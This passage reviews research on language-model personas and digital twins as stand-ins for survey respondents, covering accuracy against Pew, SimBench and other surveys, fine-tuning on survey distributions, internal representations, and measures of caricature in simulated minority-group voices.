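The details can instead come from real people. In the best-known attempt, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used each interview to build a digital twin of that person. The twins answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Their answers matched the participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if participants repeated 80% of their answers, a twin that matched 68% of their answers would score 85%.

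That result encouraged other researchers to build twins from richer records. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, point out that a twin can score this high without any information about the person. Most people's answers are fairly close to the average, so a "twin" that always gives the average answer will be fairly accurate.

Ahn and colleagues checked the objection on data similar to Park's interviews, which they did not reanalyse. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 participants answered more than 500 questions over four rounds, including some questions twice. On a comparable score, digital twins built from these records were 89.0% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers. Predicting each person's answers from the average of the other participants' answers reached 92.6%. The average also beat the language model in the three other datasets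 they examined, although by no more than three points on a 100-point scale.

A better test measures only how people differ from the average. Suppose parents' average support for school uniforms is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and one mother answers 20. Her deviation is −40. A twin that answers 58 has a deviation of only −2, so it misses almost all of her difference from the average parent. Ahn and colleagues calculate the deviation for every person and question, do the same for the predictions, and square the correlation between the two. The result is the share of people's differences that the predictions explain.

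They applied this to new studies whose participants came from the same pool as Twin-2K-500. The language model in the first three rows is GPT-4.1.

| What the prediction used | Share of people's differences explained |
|---|---|
| Empty persona | 0.10% |
| Demographic facts | 2.19% |
| Full record of earlier surveys | 4.44% |
| Regression on the same records, trained on other people's answers | 9.00% |

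The full record included psychological measures, cognitive tasks and economic preferences. Using it doubled the result obtained with the demographic facts, but the result was still very low. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or two other models did not help, and neither did telling the model to reason step by step. The regression shows that the records held more information than the model extracted. However, the regression used other people's answers to the same questions, which nobody has when the panel judges a new draft.

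Nobody could explain all of these differences, because people are inconsistent. Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, which participants answered about four weeks apart, to separate lasting differences from noise, and found that 61% were lasting. Suchecki and Florès had found that models reproduce little of what a profile leaves out about a person. The repeated answers show that most of what a digital twin misses is a stable part of that person's opinions rather than their mood that day.

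Only 6 of those 61 points came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. The other 55 were specific to particular questions. The language model recovered about a tenth of those 55 points, whereas a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

This helps explain why a longer persona adds so little. A mother's record might show that she is conscientious, careful with money and a Democratic voter, but none of that reveals that her son gets sick on long bus rides. The model did far better when the record was relevant. On ten questions about support for policies, the question-specific part it recovered made up 13.4% of the differences between people, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions. For those other questions, Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the records lacked the relevant facts or the model failed to use them.

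Most panels are meant to represent groups, so a persona doesn't have to predict any one person. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* tested whether real records help with this easier task. For each persona, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read one person's film reviews, shopping history or survey answers, then wrote the persona and guessed 11 demographic attributes. The study then represented each group with the 30 personas that matched it with the highest confidence.

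Personas built from unrelated records matched the group's real answers less closely than those built from a single label. The average mismatch was 21.2% for personas based on film reviews and 20.6% for those based on shopping, compared with 19.7% for the single label. This was partly because the model had guessed the demographics wrongly, so a woman's shopping history might represent men.

For some of the survey sources, the researchers could correct this with the participants' true demographics. Personas based on a survey about gender had an average mismatch of 23.5% on four other surveys. Assigning the same personas to the right groups lowered the mismatch to 21.1%. Using a single one-word label gave 21.4% on those surveys, so even after the correction, personas with hundreds of personal records did only about as well.

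Answers from the target survey itself were more useful. In a test on the General Social Survey, the researchers wrote personas from respondents' true demographics and their answers to 80% of the questions, then simulated answers to the remaining 20%. Across three different divisions of the questions, the mismatch was 11.1%, 13.9% and 15.3%, compared with 13.1%, 14.7% and 16.9% for a single label. The personas needed at least 40% of the questions to beat the label, and their advantage was largest for small groups.

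So a school board that has already surveyed its parents about education could reasonably build simulated critics from those answers. Buying the same parents' shopping data would probably waste money. But even the survey-based personas improved the match by only one or two respondents in a hundred. The test also covered only percentages, so it doesn't show whether the critics' objections would be more realistic.

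### Training the model on survey results

All these methods change the prompt, but training changes how the model responds to it, so the prompt can remain a single label. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, created the SubPOP dataset for this purpose. Its training set contains 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the real answers of each of 22 groups.

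In each training step, the model reads a group and a question and gives a probability to every answer option. The training then adjusts a small set of added weights to bring these probabilities closer to the group's real percentages. It measures the remaining gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p log(p / q),

where p is the share of the group that chose an option and q is the probability that the model gave it. The logarithm becomes large when q is much smaller than p, so the heaviest penalty is for neglecting an answer that many people give.

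On Pew's question about whether Donald Trump keeps his promises, D is 0.92 for the simulated respondents and 0.06 for a guess that splits answers evenly among the options, using natural logarithms. The option that 40% of real adults but only 3% of simulated ones chose adds 1.05 by itself, and the options that simulated respondents chose too often partly offset this. Training on this measure directly discourages concentrating answers on one or two options.

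Suh and colleagues tested the trained models on OpinionQA questions from polls not used in training, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' real answers, so lower is better. "Prompt" is the untrained model's best result with any of four prompts.

| Model | OpinionQA: prompt | OpinionQA: trained | General Social Survey: prompt | General Social Survey: trained |
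|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

An even guess scores 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey, so the prompted Llama-2 models barely did better than guessing. Training reduced the distance by 32% to 42%, and every trained model beat the largest prompted model. The gain was about as large on the General Social Survey as on OpinionQA, which suggests that the models had not just learned Pew's style of question. Suh and colleagues report that the gain also extended to groups absent from the training data. A second sample of real people would score about 0.03, so the models still have plenty of room to improve.

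No other method in this comparison of persona types produces nearly as large a gain, but the gain may not come mainly from learning about specific groups. Most groups answer much as the country does, so much of the gain could come from learning how Americans' answers are distributed overall. Comparing the trained model with the national percentages for each question would help settle this.

Training on individuals' answers has had different results. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained on the answers in Twin-2K-500. The spread of its answers to new questions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, so the simulated people differed from one another about as much as real people do. But its average answers became less accurate, with the typical error growing from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. It also recovered less than half as much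 of the question-specific part of people's opinions as it had before training.

A third approach is to train on the groups that a model represents worst. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) started with 63 personas that combined a country (China, Slovakia or the United States) with sex, age and education. Three open models answered one World Values Survey question 100 times as each persona, rating how important God is in their life from 1 to 10.

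The errors were large, and a model's country of origin did not predict them. The Chinese model Qwen3-4B was less accurate for Chinese personas than for the other two nationalities, because it gave high ratings where about half of real Chinese respondents answered 1. Gemma3-12B gave a 7 for almost every persona. When the Polish model Bielik-11B simulated an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it gave a 5 about 90% of the time, but 37% of the real men in that group answered 10.

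Bielik's five worst personas were all American. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the model on those groups' answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion, which took less than 15 minutes on one processor. All five personas then came closer to the real answers to the question about God, with the distance falling by 16.8% on average. But the five worst personas were now all elderly Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele concluded from a breakdown by country that the training had moved the error to other groups instead of removing it.

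This experiment is weaker evidence than SubPOP because it rests on a single test question. It also trained the model on each group's most common answer, whereas Suh and colleagues used the percentage of the group that chose each answer, so its training didn't reward reproducing minority views. Its main lesson is that anyone who trains a model to represent one group better should also test the groups they left out.

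### Encoding an identity and using it

When a persona barely changes a model's answers, the model may have learned nothing useful about the group, or it may have learned something useful but not use it when answering. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tried to separate these two explanations by examining the internals of Mistral-7B, a small open model.

The study covers 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. Robbani first measured how differently each pair of groups had answered Pew's surveys. He then gave the model prompts describing each group and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers, at 1,089 places. Groups with similar opinions should produce similar activity. The correlation between the differences in survey answers and the differences in activity measures how well the model internally represents the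 real differences between groups.

The match was fairly good at the best individual attention heads, which are small components that pass information between the words in a prompt. After correction for picking the best of many heads, the correlation was about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income. For groups defined by race and religion, it was only 0.2 to 0.3 and depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. So a developer who has checked a panel on party and income can't assume it also works for race.

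Replacing the whole identity in the prompt with another moved the model's answers towards the new group's real ones by only about 0.004, or roughly 1% of the total error of about 0.37. In one example, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points in the survey, but by only 1.7 in the model's answers. The shift was slightly larger for a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions, at 3.9% of its error.

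Robbani also copied the model's internal activity for one group into its processing of a prompt about another. If the model relies on that activity, its answers should shift towards the group the activity came from. The only effect that survived strict statistical correction was for groups defined by race and political ideology, which the model arranged relatively poorly. The best-arranged groups showed no reliable effect at any single layer. So how well the model arranged the groups internally did not predict whether it used that arrangement, although six types of group are too few to establish how the two are related.

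Predicting a group's answers from the language model's internal activity is somewhat more accurate than asking the model for them. For groups defined by age and party, a simple statistical model trained on the activity had an error of 0.211, compared with 0.300 for the language model's own answers. But averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question gave an error of only 0.133. The activity also contained almost no information about which groups would agree most with a particular statement. The internal arrangement of the groups is accurate when averaged over hundreds of questions, but too imprecise to be useful for any single question.

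Robbani suggests that training like SubPOP's may teach a model things it has already encoded, which could explain why the benefit fades on unfamiliar surveys. This explanation is untested, and it is doubtful that the benefit does fade, since Suh and colleagues got about as good results on the General Social Survey as on OpinionQA. Their training also reduced Mistral-7B's error by more than a third, so the model can give better answers than it does with only a persona prompt.

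The internal arrangement looked similar in Qwen3-8B and in two versions of it that other researchers had trained to simulate people. But Robbani copied activity between groups only in Mistral-7B, so the finding that a model may encode an identity without using it rests on one small model. He also read that model's answers from the probabilities of the option letters. Meister and colleagues compared this method with others and found that it made larger models look worse than they were.

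Larger models do respond to the persona. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned GPT-4.1's predictions to different participants, the share of the differences between people that the predictions explained fell from 4.44% to almost nothing, which could not happen if the model had ignored the personas. The models that Suchecki and Florès tested had the opposite problem to Mistral's, and their answers matched the profile much more closely than real people's answers do. A developer can check which problem a panel has by changing only the identity in the prompt and comparing the shift in the answers with the difference between the two real groups' answers.

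## How closely personas match public surveys

Studies that compare simulated respondents with public surveys have reached very different conclusions, partly because they asked different survey questions. A persona prompt that includes someone's party will usually predict their vote, but is much less likely to predict what they think of a war that began last month.

### Votes, then opinions

Early optimism about personas came from simulated votes. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backstories of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had it vote as each of them in the presidential elections from 2012 to 2020. The simulated votes correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, according to the overview *AI-generated survey data*, but the method failed for independents, who identify with neither party.

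Party probably explains both results. Most American partisans vote for their own party's candidate, so a model that has learned this rule will get nearly all their votes right, but the rule can't predict how independents vote. High correlations on votes are therefore weak evidence that personas will match surveys on questions where party doesn't predict the answer.

OpinionQA tested models on many such questions, with much less encouraging results. Santurkar and colleagues found that the models' default opinions differed from those of American groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Every demographic group was closer to the population as a whole than any model was. The groups with the worst match included Mormons, widowed people and people over 65. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, made the match worse.

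Persona prompts brought the models only slightly closer to the groups they were simulating, and substantial differences remained. These models are now old, but the newer model in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* also gained little from group labels.

### Digital twins of Pew's panel

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) at Pew Research Center tested a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with much richer personas. Pew's American Trends Panel consists of randomly selected adults who regularly answer its surveys. The researchers chose three of these surveys, from January, March and April 2026, and used the model to build a digital twin of each respondent. The three simulated samples had 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 members.

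Pew Research Center gave the twins far more information than most simulated panels get. Each profile contained the person's demographics, county, religious attendance and recent votes, along with 71 answers from a 2025 survey about political attitudes. It also included an "expert reflection", in which GPT-5.1, playing a social scientist, described what the profile implied. In one reflection, it inferred that a young city-dweller with a degree who is online almost constantly probably sees a wide range of news sources.

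The twins answered questions one at a time, in the same order and language as their human counterparts, with their earlier answers in the prompt. The March and April simulations began the day after each real survey closed, which left little time for opinion to change. The January simulations ran over several weeks because that survey was used to test different configurations.

Even so, the percentage of twins choosing each answer option differed from the real percentage by an average of 12 points across nearly 300 questions. On about 28% of the questions, the average gap was more than 15 points. A 12-point error on a yes-or-no question would turn an even split into 62 to 38. With four options, 24% of the simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match the real ones.

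Some of the largest errors occurred where the twins answered almost unanimously. Pew Research Center asked whether the United States or China benefits more from trade between them. Nearly all the twins (98%) said China, but only 42% of real adults did, and another 19% weren't sure. In another question, 88% of the twins said India's influence in the world had been growing, compared with 30% of real adults. These look like the answers of someone who follows world affairs. A model trained on a lot of text about trade may be giving the answer it rates most likely to be correct instead of estimating how many people would choose it.

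On 47% of the questions, at least one answer option attracted no twins at all. This never happened in the human surveys.

### Opinions that move

The twins also missed a fall in President Trump's popularity. Pew Research Center found that 37% of adults approved of his performance in January and 34% in April, but the twins put his approval at 46% both times. Simply repeating the 40% approval that Pew had found the previous autumn would have been more accurate. That figure was off by 3 points in January and 6 in April, compared with 9 and 12 for the twins.

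Most of the error came from Republicans. In April, 69% of real Republicans and 88% of simulated ones approved of Trump (both figures include people who lean towards the party). For Democrats, the figures were 5% and 8%.

The same problem appeared in questions about the conflict with Iran that began in February 2026. The table shows the gap between the two parties in percentage points, calculated from Pew's results.

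| Share who ... | Real gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|
| approve of Trump's performance (January) | 66 | 81 |
| approve of the strikes against Iran | 58 | 84 |
| are confident in Trump's decisions on Iran | 59 | 85 |
| think the US is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties | 46 | 84 |
| think the conflict will make Iranians worse off | 39 | 81 |
| accept people filming immigration officers | 28 | 27 |
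| accept immigration officers covering their faces | 56 | 34 |

In the first five rows, the simulated gap stays between 81 and 85 points, while the real one ranges from 39 to 66. The model seems to have applied one general estimate of how far the parties disagree about Trump to all five questions. For example, 94% of simulated Democrats thought the conflict would leave Iranians worse off, compared with 56% of real ones.

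The last row shows a different failure. Only 35% of simulated Republicans accepted officers covering their faces, compared with 67% of real ones. The dispute over masks intensified in the winter of 2025–26, so the model may have had little text about it to learn from. Pew chose the questions about Iran and immigration as examples of failure, so the model's errors on them are probably larger than average.

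Errors also varied between groups. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith and colleagues report an average error of 16.1 points for Republicans and 15.1 for Black adults, compared with 12.5 for White adults. Survey results for small groups are noisier, which may have added a little to the error for Black adults. In a group of 600 people, a figure of 25% would typically be off by one or two points by chance. But noise can't explain the result for Republicans, who make up nearly half the sample.

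### Two models, two electorates

A persona panel's answers also depend on which model produces them. Pew Research Center repeated the January survey with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, using the same people and profiles. The average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Opus. These totals are fairly close, but the two simulated publics were very different:

| Percentage who ... | Real | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
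|---|---|---|---|
| are dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69 | 70 | 100 |
| say their side has been losing more often than winning | 63 | 63 | 100 |
| see clear solutions to most big issues | 56 | 25 | 57 |
| approve very strongly of Trump (his 2024 voters) | 65 | 46 | 88 |
| say Republicans in Congress must support Trump's policies (Republicans) | 38 | 19 | 73 |

GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of a scale and Opus the middle, so GPT-5.1's simulated Trump voters were devoted supporters while Opus's were lukewarm. The two models also disagreed about whether Republicans like Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. 74% of Republicans actually had a favourable view of him. Opus put this share at 85%, while GPT-5.1 had 63% viewing him unfavourably.

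Neither model was consistently better on any topic. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists 23 questions on which at least one model had an average error of 5 points or less. Both models were that accurate on whether people have a retirement account, but on almost no other question. For example, GPT-5.1 was accurate on the question about officers' masks, while Opus was off by 21 points. A developer therefore can't pick the better model for a subject without some real answers to check against.

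Running a panel on two models is an easy way to find unreliable results, since at least one model must be wrong when they disagree. But both can be wrong even when they agree. For example, both models predicted that nearly every American was worried about the price of gasoline, when the real figure was 68%.

Opus's estimates of opinion on abortion look accurate only when answers are combined. It estimated that 62% of adults want abortion to be legal in all or most cases, close to the real 60%. But it also estimated that only 13% want it to be legal in all cases and none want it to be illegal in all cases, when the real figures are 23% and 11%. Averaged over the four options, each model's error is about 10 points, larger than the 8-point error from assigning 25% to every option.

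### How far Pew's result generalises

Pew Research Center acknowledges that asking a model directly for a group's answers generally estimates percentages more accurately than simulating people one at a time, as Doudkin also found. Pew used twins because they let researchers break down the results by any characteristic and see where the errors arise. So the 12-point error doesn't measure everything the model has learned about public opinion, but it is more relevant to persona critics, who also answer one at a time.

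Lack of information is also unlikely to explain why Pew's twins did badly. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with twins built from their answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 19 studies with 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person and their twin was only 0.20. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without the personal data.

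Pew has an interest in the outcome, since its work depends on surveys of real people, and it says speaking to the public is essential to measuring opinion. But it published its prompts and the full list of profile variables, so sceptics can repeat the test. It also acknowledges that newer models and better methods might reduce the errors. The surveys were mostly about American politics, where opinion can change quickly and parties matter a lot, so the average might differ for other subjects.

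### A benchmark beyond American politics

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of subjects. It combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. The researchers described a group to the model and asked what percentage would choose each option, so the test doesn't simulate individuals. For models that have only learned to continue text, they used token probabilities instead of asking for percentages.

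The score compares the model's error with that of an even guess:

S = 100 × (1 − model's distance / even guess's distance),

where distance is total variation, the share of people who would have to change their answers. The even guess's distance is an average over the whole dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, an even guess scores about 0, and anything worse is negative.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8, which means its error was still about 59% as large as that of an even guess. GPT-4.1 scored 34.6. Most of the models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models usually did better, but reasoning at length before answering made little difference.

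Newer models may well score higher on SimBench. Among eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and models have generally been improving on such tests. But eight models are too few to establish a rule, and Pew's results suggest that a much newer model can still make large errors when it simulates people one by one.

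For five of the surveys, Hu and colleagues also compared predictions for the whole population with predictions for one group on the same question. All five models in this comparison did 1.3 to 4.6 points worse on groups. The drop was 1.2 points for groups defined by gender, 1.5 for age, 5.0 for political affiliation and 9.9 for how religious people are. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which groups differ, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions. Even so, a persona critic defined by faith or politics needs more checking than one defined by age.

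SimBench also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text-continuing program into an assistant that follows requests. On questions where nearly everyone gives the same answer, this training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the questions that divided people most evenly, the training made the predictions worse. Hu and colleagues attribute the harm to the training concentrating a model's answers on a few options.

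This comparison has two weaknesses. The models' answers were measured as token probabilities before the training and as stated percentages after it, so some of the difference may come from the method. The untrained models may also do well on divisive questions only because they spread their answers evenly, a pattern that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. The result therefore more strongly suggests that assistants do badly on divisive questions than that untrained models understand those questions.

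### Party as a shortcut

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) also found the largest errors for Republicans. The paper is an unfinished draft from January 2026, and its abstract mentions 18 models while its tables list about 30. Each model simulated respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of over 17,000 people, and answered 30 questions about whether they supported various policies.

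Claude 3 Haiku matched people's individual answers most often, at 72%. Always predicting the majority opinion would have matched about 57%, judging by the draft's figures. Gemini 2.0 Flash estimated overall support for the policies most accurately, with an average error of 8 points. GPT-5 mini's average error was 14 points, but it correctly predicted which side the majority took on 27 of the 30 policies. Every model's estimate of support was off by more than 26 points for at least one policy.

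The personas matched individual parties considerably less well than they matched the whole population. Claude 3 Haiku's median error was 8 points for the whole population but 12 for Democrats, 16 for independents and 24 for Republicans. This can happen when simulated Democrats are too far to the left and simulated Republicans too far to the right, because the errors partly cancel in the total. Republicans had the largest error in every model except GPT-5 mini, where independents did.

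Shor and colleagues also examined which facts about a person predicted their answers. Party predicted the models' answers much more strongly than real people's, and the models made little accurate use of other characteristics. The draft therefore describes the models as relying on partisan stereotypes.

Another of its conclusions, that models get much worse for rare groups such as Black Republicans, has less support. The detailed figures are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Its average error was 27 points for the 121 Black Republicans in the survey and 29 for the 4,156 White ones. It got the majority position of Black Republicans wrong on half the policies, compared with a sixth for White Republicans. But with only 121 people, the survey's figures for Black Republicans could be off by up to 9 points, enough to change the majority position on a close question. This model's accuracy seems to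 have depended more on whether a group was Republican than on whether it was rare.

In the draft, Shor and colleagues also tested whether the order of the facts in the prompt matters. They simulated 200 respondents 100 times with GPT-3.5 Turbo, shuffling the same facts each time. Support for one restriction on abortion ranged from 21% to 41% across the runs. The typical variation was smaller, with a standard deviation of 4 points for that question and between 1 and 4 points for all 30 questions. Some of this variation may come from the model answering differently each time, even when the order stays the same. Repeating a single order many times would show how much the shuffling added.

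### A score above 0.90

One of the more favourable results comes from Chile. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) built a persona for each person in a random sample of 1,482 adults who had been interviewed face to face in 2024, and tested the personas on 16 questions. Their main result was "excellent performance" on questions about trust in institutions, with accuracy above 0.90.

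In their results, only the question about trust in political parties reaches this level. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all had an accuracy of 0.940 on it, with identical scores on every other measure. This would be a strange coincidence if each model were predicting individuals, and there is a simpler explanation.

Suppose a model gives the same answer for everyone, and a share p of real people gave that answer. Its accuracy is then p. Precision is how often each predicted answer is correct, averaged across answers and weighted by how common each one is among real people. The model's one answer has a precision of p and a weight of p, and the other answers add nothing, so the total is p². For p = 0.940, this gives 0.884, and the reported precision is 0.883. The F1-score, which combines precision with the share of people giving each answer whom the model predicted correctly, would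 be 2p²/(1 + p) = 0.911, as reported.

So the three models almost certainly gave the same answer for all 1,482 personas. That answer was usually correct because hardly anyone in Chile trusts political parties, but the personas contributed nothing to it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both had an accuracy of 0.893 on trust in Congress, which fits the same pattern.

The results were much weaker when opinions were more divided. Thirteen models rated the country's economy on a five-point scale, and their answers matched people's 44% to 55% of the time. Adding political interests and ideology to the demographic facts made some models more accurate and others less. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 53% to 55%, while GPT-4o's fell from 49% to 44%.

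González-Bustamante and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely personas matched surveys for men and women, or for urban and rural areas. They did not test education or income. They caution that the result doesn't rule out bias, and say further tests should compare the full spread of answers. Two consultancies funded the work.

### Easy questions and hard ones

A question is easy when the people simulated agree, since a model only has to find the common answer. Votes and other partisan questions are also fairly easy if the prompt includes the person's party and party members follow the party line, because the model can infer the answer from the party. That inference produces large errors when many members disagree with their party, as a third of Republicans did over the strikes on Iran.

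Personas may also match surveys better on questions that are polled often. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested a simulation called THESEUS for Verasight, a polling company with its own human panel. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on which party people wanted to vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct the model's mistakes.

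Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes a similar contrast in the company's first study. Overall results for frequently asked political questions were off by no more than 4 points, but errors for groups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest.

But personas don't always match surveys well on questions that have been asked for years. More than 120 of the questions in Pew Research Center's test had appeared in its earlier surveys, and the average error on these was 12 points, the same as for the whole set. Perhaps only a few questions, such as presidential approval, get enough coverage for a model to learn the usual answer. Even then, the answer it learns may be out of date, as it was for Pew's twins.

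Personas can also have difficulty with questions about people's own lives. Of adults in Pew Research Center's surveys, 54% reported sleeping seven to nine hours a night, compared with 31% of the twins. Similarly, 13% of the adults but only 1% of the twins reported having visited at least ten foreign countries. Profiles contain little information about sleep or travel. Doudkin's simulated panels had a similar problem with emergency-room visits.

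The scores for individual datasets in SimBench show how much the subject and country matter. Hu and colleagues report the following for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Dataset | Score |
|---|---|
| OpinionQA (American opinion surveys) | 67 |
| Afrobarometer (African opinion surveys) | 48 |
| European Social Survey | 45 |
| Latinobarómetro (Latin American opinion surveys) | 20 |
| Choices between gambles | 6 |
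| A questionnaire on manipulativeness | −9 |
| Ratings of jokes | −19 |

The high score for OpinionQA may partly reflect memorization, because its questions and results have been public since 2023. Hu and colleagues suggest that models do badly on traits such as manipulativeness because their training discourages them from expressing such attitudes. For the same reason, a persona critic based on a model trained to be considerate may have trouble playing a parent whose real objection is selfish or prejudiced, even if many parents share that objection.

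## Caricature and outsiders' views of minority groups

Surveys with fixed answers can show only that simulated people pick some answers too often. A persona critic writes in its own words, so it can make other mistakes. One is caricature, which exaggerates the traits that supposedly define the group, for example by turning a comment on a bus route into a speech about heritage. Another is misportrayal, which describes the group's life the way outsiders would. Both are especially risky for minority groups, because the people reading the simulated comments often know too little about the group to notice. Pew's digital twins had larger errors for Black adults than for White adults, but percentages can't show what those twins would have written in open-ended answers.

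### How to measure caricature

A caricature exaggerates features that really do set its subject apart, so people can still recognise the subject. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) turns this idea into a measurement for text. It describes each simulation by its context, model, persona and topic, which give the method its name.

Suppose we want to test how a model simulates a non-binary person commenting on how to read guitar music. The method needs three sets of 100 texts:

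- comments that "a nonbinary person" posted to an online forum on how to read guitar music
- comments that "a person" posted on the same topic
- comments that "a nonbinary person" posted, with no topic given

The second set shows what the model writes about guitar music by default, and the third shows what it writes when the prompt specifies only that the author is non-binary.

The next step is to check whether the persona makes any difference. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, learns from 80% of the comments on guitar music to tell those by "a nonbinary person" from those by "a person", then sorts the remaining 20%. If it is right only half the time, it does no better than chance, and the simulation can't be a caricature because nothing distinguishes it from the simulation of "a person". This step ruled out none of the personas. When the model answered interview questions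 instead of posting on a forum, the classifier's average accuracy was above 95% for every persona.

People's backgrounds do affect what they say, so being recognisable isn't a fault in itself. The method therefore measures how the comments differ. It finds the words that are significantly more common in the comments without a topic than in those without a persona (the persona words), and the reverse (the topic words). For a non-binary person on how to dress for a funeral, the persona words included "gender", "identity" and "society", and the topic words included "funeral", "dress" and "dark". A language model converts each word, as used in these comments, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting the average of the topic words from the average of the persona words gives an axis running from the topic to the persona.

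Each comment also becomes a list of numbers, and its similarity to the axis is a number between −1 and 1. If c is the average similarity for a set of comments, the exaggeration score is

(c(simulation) − c(no persona)) / (c(no topic) − c(no persona)).

A score of 0 means the simulated comments are as close to the topic as those of an unspecified person. A score of 1 means they are as focused on the persona as if the model had received no topic.

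In an invented example, a model comments on a proposed school bus route as a Hispanic parent. The average similarity to the axis is −0.30 when an unspecified parent comments on the route, 0.40 when a Hispanic parent comments on no particular topic, and −0.02 when a Hispanic parent comments on the route. The score is (−0.02 + 0.30) / (0.40 + 0.30) = 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40, which places the comments two-fifths of the way from remarks about the bus route to general remarks about being Hispanic.

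The calculation is easy to run because it uses no comments from real people, but this also limits what it can show. A real Hispanic parent might object that the school announces route changes only in English. That specific, useful objection would still raise the score if it used the persona words.

A low score can also hide a stereotype. When GPT-4 posted as a woman without being given a topic, it wrote that she was pleased with her new vacuum cleaner. "Vacuum" and "cleaner" therefore became persona words, but the simulated women rarely used them when discussing other topics. Cheng and colleagues found several gender stereotypes in these comments despite the low scores.

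### What GPT-4 exaggerated

The forum experiment used 14 personas besides the unspecified person, and topics ranging from single words such as "health" to detailed questions. Exaggeration was highest for the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. In the interview format, the 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona in the top five. The male and female personas scored lowest, and Asian personas also scored fairly low.

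The comments on guitar music illustrate a high score. One simulated non-binary person wrote about expressing themselves beyond the limits of gender and said almost nothing about reading music. On cars, another praised vehicles with a gender-neutral design, while the simulated men described a particular Ford or Honda they had bought.

General topics produced more exaggeration than specific ones, and uncontroversial topics more than controversial ones. The five topics with the most exaggeration included health, relationships, and finance and business. Cheng and colleagues then wrote prompts about health at five levels of detail, from the single word "health" to a question about the best thing the person had done for their mental health during a dark period. Exaggeration scores fell as the prompts became more specific. Perhaps a one-word topic gives the model so little to respond to that it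 relies on the persona instead.

Persona critics usually comment on a detailed draft, which should lower the risk of caricature. A developer can reduce the risk further by asking about one part of the draft at a time, such as the length of the bus ride. But these results come from the 2023 version of GPT-4, and the ranking of personas may differ for current models. The method works with any model that produces text, so a developer can run it on their own panel.

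### Comparing models with members and outsiders

To find out whether a simulated group sounds like the real one, we need to know what real members say. Wang and colleagues surveyed 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered questions as themselves, and 100 people outside the group answered as they imagined a member would.

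Four models then answered the same questions 100 times as each identity, following the instruction "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America." The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. All runs took place in July and August 2023.

One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Each group also received two political questions on subjects such as immigration or gun regulation, where an existing survey showed that identity mattered most. Everyone answered in their own words.

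Wang and colleagues measured similarity in six ways. Two compare the words used, two compare the meaning of the sentences, and two compare ratings of each answer on a five-point scale. Before comparing the texts, they removed phrases that named the identity, such as "as a woman", so that these couldn't decide the result. With four models, this gives 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers.

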